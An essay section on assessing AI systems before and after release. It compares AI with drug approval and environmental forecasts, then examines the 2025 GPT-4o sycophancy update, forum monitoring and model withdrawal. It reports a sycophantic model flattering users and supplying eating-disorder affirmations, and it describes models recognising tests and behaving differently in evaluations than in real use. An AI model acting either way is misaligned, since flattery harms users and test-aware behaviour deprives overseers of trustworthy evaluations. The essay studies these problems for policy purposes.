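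Both Castro and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compare AI models to speech, which the US government can seldom require people to submit for approval. A rule about whether a model can break into a power station seems fairly easy to defend against this objection, but a rule about how warm or persuasive a chatbot may be comes much closer to regulating what it says. Some of the long-term effects that most need study may therefore be the hardest to regulate in the United States. Requiring a company to run a trial and publish the results would probably be easier to defend in court than banning it from selling a friendly chatbot.

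Finally, approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If a regulator certifies a model after weak tests, users may trust it more than they should, and the developer can use the approval as an excuse when something goes wrong. Supporters of required approval point out that the FDA's standards improved along with the science of clinical trials. A veto also gives companies a reason to invest in better tests, and few have such a reason while testing is optional. This is a good argument for starting with harms that researchers already know how to measure. For other harms, the regulator should state on the certificate what nobody has tested.

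## How well assessments predict, and what to watch after release

Governments have required assessments of drugs and large construction projects for decades, so researchers have compared many of them with what happened afterwards. AI has no such record. The AI forecasts that people have checked against outcomes so far mostly concern capabilities and revenue over a year or two, not the effects of a particular release. Other fields are the best guide available, though each differs from AI in important ways.

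### Drugs, building projects and false alarms

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), 32% of them later had a new safety problem serious enough for the agency to act. The FDA added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and issued 59 safety announcements. Three drugs left the market. For half of the affected drugs, the first of these actions came more than four years after approval.

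Later safety problems don't necessarily mean the original trials were careless. Rare or slow harms may show up only once more people take a drug for longer, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Problems were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline, and among those with accelerated approval, which usually relies on surrogate outcomes. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of them (69%), typically about two years after approval. This count includes routine additions to the label's precautions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 32%.

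Few drugs are withdrawn entirely after approval. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%) were later taken off the market. If regulators withdraw drugs when they should, then before approval they more often miss a harm that calls for a warning than approve a drug that should never have been sold.

This is probably closer to a best case for AI than an average one, because companies had to test these drugs under strict rules and the molecules stayed the same afterwards. The figures don't imply that a third of AI releases will cause serious harm, since drugs act directly on people who are already ill. They also leave out harm to people who never took the drug, and useful drugs that the FDA turned down.

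Like AI assessments, environmental impact statements have to predict what a project will do to everyone and everything around it. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 American statements with the results. Fewer than a third were clearly close to what happened. Few were clearly wrong, largely because many were too vague to be wrong. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) examined predictions that were precise enough to test. Their average accuracy was 44%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect prediction. It was 33% where the impact turned out worse than predicted and 53% for the rest.

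These audits are old, and the effects of a mine or a dam are local and physical, whereas an AI model can reach every country within a day. The audits' numbers therefore don't apply to AI. But vague predictions are a problem in AI assessments too. For example, no later evidence could contradict the prediction that "voice cloning may reduce trust in telephone calls".

Assessors can also warn of a harm that doesn't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or governments had never regulated the supposed danger.

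This is good evidence that critics call warnings false too readily. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner started with a list of warnings that critics had called false, not a sample of all warnings. Some false alarms can never appear on such a list. If a developer permanently withheld a harmless voice-cloning app, nobody would find out that it was harmless.

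### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an AI assessment concerns an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model very *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or about to do something harmful.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before launching the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users, but also with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In-house experts spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version.

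The automated results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and its researchers' work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI launched the new version because the numbers were favourable, despite its experts' vague unease.

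The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judged the update by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had started using as an extra signal in training. People often give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, so training could make the model more flattering and the trial would count this as an improvement. A more independent check would have measured something OpenAI had not trained the model to improve, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later.

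OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise and some worse replies. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

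*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trial looked good. The last promise is probably the most valuable, because testers who are uneasy about a model could delay its release before anyone has found a way to measure the problem. It also gives managers more discretion, so OpenAI would need to record testers' warnings and how it responded to them.

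### A slower change

The April failure was so obvious that users found it within days. How people used the same model had been changing more gradually for almost a year. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a large discussion forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to sort the posts by subject, then checked whether the trend for each subject changed around major releases.

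Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to increase when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. To find out how soon anyone could have noticed, Dai and colleagues ran a monitoring method on the old posts in chronological order. It raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the sycophantic update drew wide public attention to the subject.

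Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so Dai and colleagues used tests that keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a limit they set at 10%, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers still had the benefit of hindsight, because they already knew that therapy was worth tracking. The date of the alert also depended on how well the software had learned to recognise posts about therapy. With categories based on the forum's first 16 weeks, the method never raised an alert. An increase in posts also doesn't prove harm. About 20% of the posts on therapy described ChatGPT's positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alert in October 2024 would have been a good reason to start a trial with people who used ChatGPT for emotional support, but not to withdraw the model.

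Online forums are easy to monitor and can reveal harms that no one thought to test for. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) examined 18 months of Reddit posts about harm from AI. The total rose steadily as more people used AI, so the study looked for types of harm that were growing faster than the rest. Complaints about the privacy and security of AI agents increased steeply in early 2026, when several new agents appeared. However, forum users are younger, more male and better educated than the general population, and they post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Forums will also miss harms to people who don't post, such as a pensioner who loses money to a voice-cloning scam.

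### When a model recognises a test

Evidence from real use is becoming more important because some evidence from tests is getting weaker. A test is informative only if a dangerous model is less likely to pass it than a safe one. Suppose 95% of safe models pass a test but only 20% of dangerous ones do, and assessors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If the model passes, that chance drops to about 2%. But if dangerous models always recognised the test and then behaved like safe ones, they would pass just as often, and the chance would stay at 10%. If they recognised the test half the time, the chance would fall only to about 6%.

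Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). That article is a Chinese press report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026.

That figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic's own audit is a little more informative. An automated judge found that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

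Models can behave differently in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Developers therefore need to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI says it has started to do, rather than lower every score by a fixed amount.

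This problem should be smaller in trials where people use a model for their own purposes, because those conversations are hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. It is greatest for invented scenarios, which are also the cheapest tests and the easiest to run before release.

### Planning the follow-up

If a third of approved drugs need a serious new warning later, assessors should expect to make mistakes and plan how to find them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) observes that AI systems are checked almost entirely before release, with little in place to monitor them in use. Developers can't easily add monitoring later. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that records of failures, of how much people used a system, and of the conditions they used it under may be lost for good if nobody collects them from the start.

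The first step is to write down predictions that could turn out to be wrong, each with a number and a date. For the voice-cloning app that might disrupt hospital calls, the plan could look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Indicator | Prediction before release | When to check | Result that requires action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed frauds per million cloned calls | Fewer than 5 | Every month | More than 10 in two months running | Restrict the app to verified users |
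| Hospitals with a verified call-back line | 60% after six months | Month 6 | Under 30% | Open the app in no new regions |
| Urgent test results that reach patients within a day | A fall of less than 1 percentage point, relative to regions without the app | Months 6, 12 and 24 | A fall of more than 3 points | Suspend the app in the regions affected |

The gap between the prediction and the trigger leaves room for ordinary error. Requiring two bad months in a row also prevents most false alarms. If chance alone would push the fraud rate over the limit in 5% of months, a single-month rule would have a 71% chance of raising a false alarm within two years, compared with about 5% for the two-month rule. The two-month rule allows an extra month of fraud when the problem is real, so a much higher rate should trigger action at once.

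One result can't show whether an assessor's probabilities are accurate, since an event with a 10% chance will sometimes happen. But if an institute gives 30 different harms a 10% chance each, about three should occur. If eight do, either the institute was too optimistic or it had bad luck that occurs less than 1% of the time (provided the harms are unrelated). Assessors can learn this only if they keep every prediction, including the embarrassing ones, and publish the results together.

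A comparison group is the hardest part to preserve, because it disappears once everyone has the capability. For an update to an existing product, the developer could leave a random 1% of users on the old version for a year. With 100 million users, that would be a million people, and researchers need only about 20,000 in each group to detect a rise in severe depressive episodes from 1% to 1.3%. OpenAI already makes comparisons like this before an update and would only have to continue them for longer. These comparisons can't measure effects on people who don't use the product, so the plan for voice cloning compares whole regions.

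Incident reports are best for harms that are rare and easy to recognise. A hospital that learns of a patient who ignored a genuine call can describe what happened, and a single report might reveal a pathway that nobody had drawn. Reports are much less useful for measuring how common a harm is. If they double in a month, the app may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or a newspaper may have told readers where to complain. The first indicator in the table therefore divides frauds by calls. Someone also has to act on the reports, and Bengio and colleagues include clear procedures for passing concerns up an organisation among the priorities for protecting users' mental health.

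Assessors should revise the plan as people find new uses for a system. In the final stage of their evaluation method, Schwartz and colleagues ask whether the earlier safeguards still work and who on site would notice a major change. In a school, for example, teachers might see pupils deferring to a chatbot long before exam results fell. When assessors add new indicators, they should keep the old ones so that a developer can't quietly drop a prediction that is going badly.

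### Why withdrawal gets harder

The plan is useful only if somebody can carry out the actions in its last column. In April 2025 OpenAI could easily reverse the update because people had used it for only a few days and the previous version was still available. Removing GPT-4o itself was much harder.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which people had used for almost 15 months, with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Over the next week, the forum that Dai and colleagues studied received about 700 posts a day, up from its usual 125. Of the 4,898 posts that week, 1,332 (27%) complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of these complaints involved therapy, companionship or a sense of emotional loss. Yet by OpenAI's count, fewer than 2% of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or emotional matters. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

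These posts show that a small share of use can produce a large share of the resistance to withdrawal. They don't prove that GPT-4o had harmed anyone. People who disliked the change had the most reason to post, and some may have just preferred the old model's style. Dai and colleagues conclude that OpenAI misjudged how strongly users would react, although signs of their attachment had been visible for months.

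This is a problem for a threshold based on dependence. The more people depend on a chatbot, the stronger the case for acting, but the more it hurts them to lose it. Suppose that a system does each user $3 more harm than good every month, and that withdrawing it would prevent this for the 24 months until something better arrives. Withdrawal then saves $72 per user. Suppose also that each month of use adds $6 to what a user would lose by giving it up, because of habits, stored conversations or work built around it. After six months, withdrawal would cost each user $36 and would be worthwhile. After 12 months, it would cost $72, which cancels the saving. A check at 18 months would find the same monthly harm, but withdrawal would then cost $108, more than it would save.

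Firms become dependent too, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests. For instance, a clinic that has used voice cloning for two years may have stopped recording patients' voices in any other format. A regulator might then hesitate to suspend the app, even after hospitals had missed the target in the plan.

Developers can make withdrawing a system less disruptive by preparing early. They can let users export their conversations, keep the previous version running for some months, and require large customers to maintain a fallback and test it once a year. Where people have become attached to a chatbot, advance notice and a gradual change are likely to be kinder than sudden removal. But notice is the wrong policy for a tool that criminals are using, because it gives them time to use it more. Developers should therefore state in the plan, for each trigger, whether they will phase the system out or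 switch it off that day.

The law can also provide for limited measures. In the drug record, regulators added warnings far more often than they removed products, and AI systems could similarly be restricted instead of removed. A developer could stop accepting new users, turn off the feature that causes the harm or limit the system to supervised settings, while existing users keep the parts they rely on. Stopping new sign-ups is especially useful when the evidence is still unclear, because it keeps more people from becoming dependent on the system without taking anything away from existing users.
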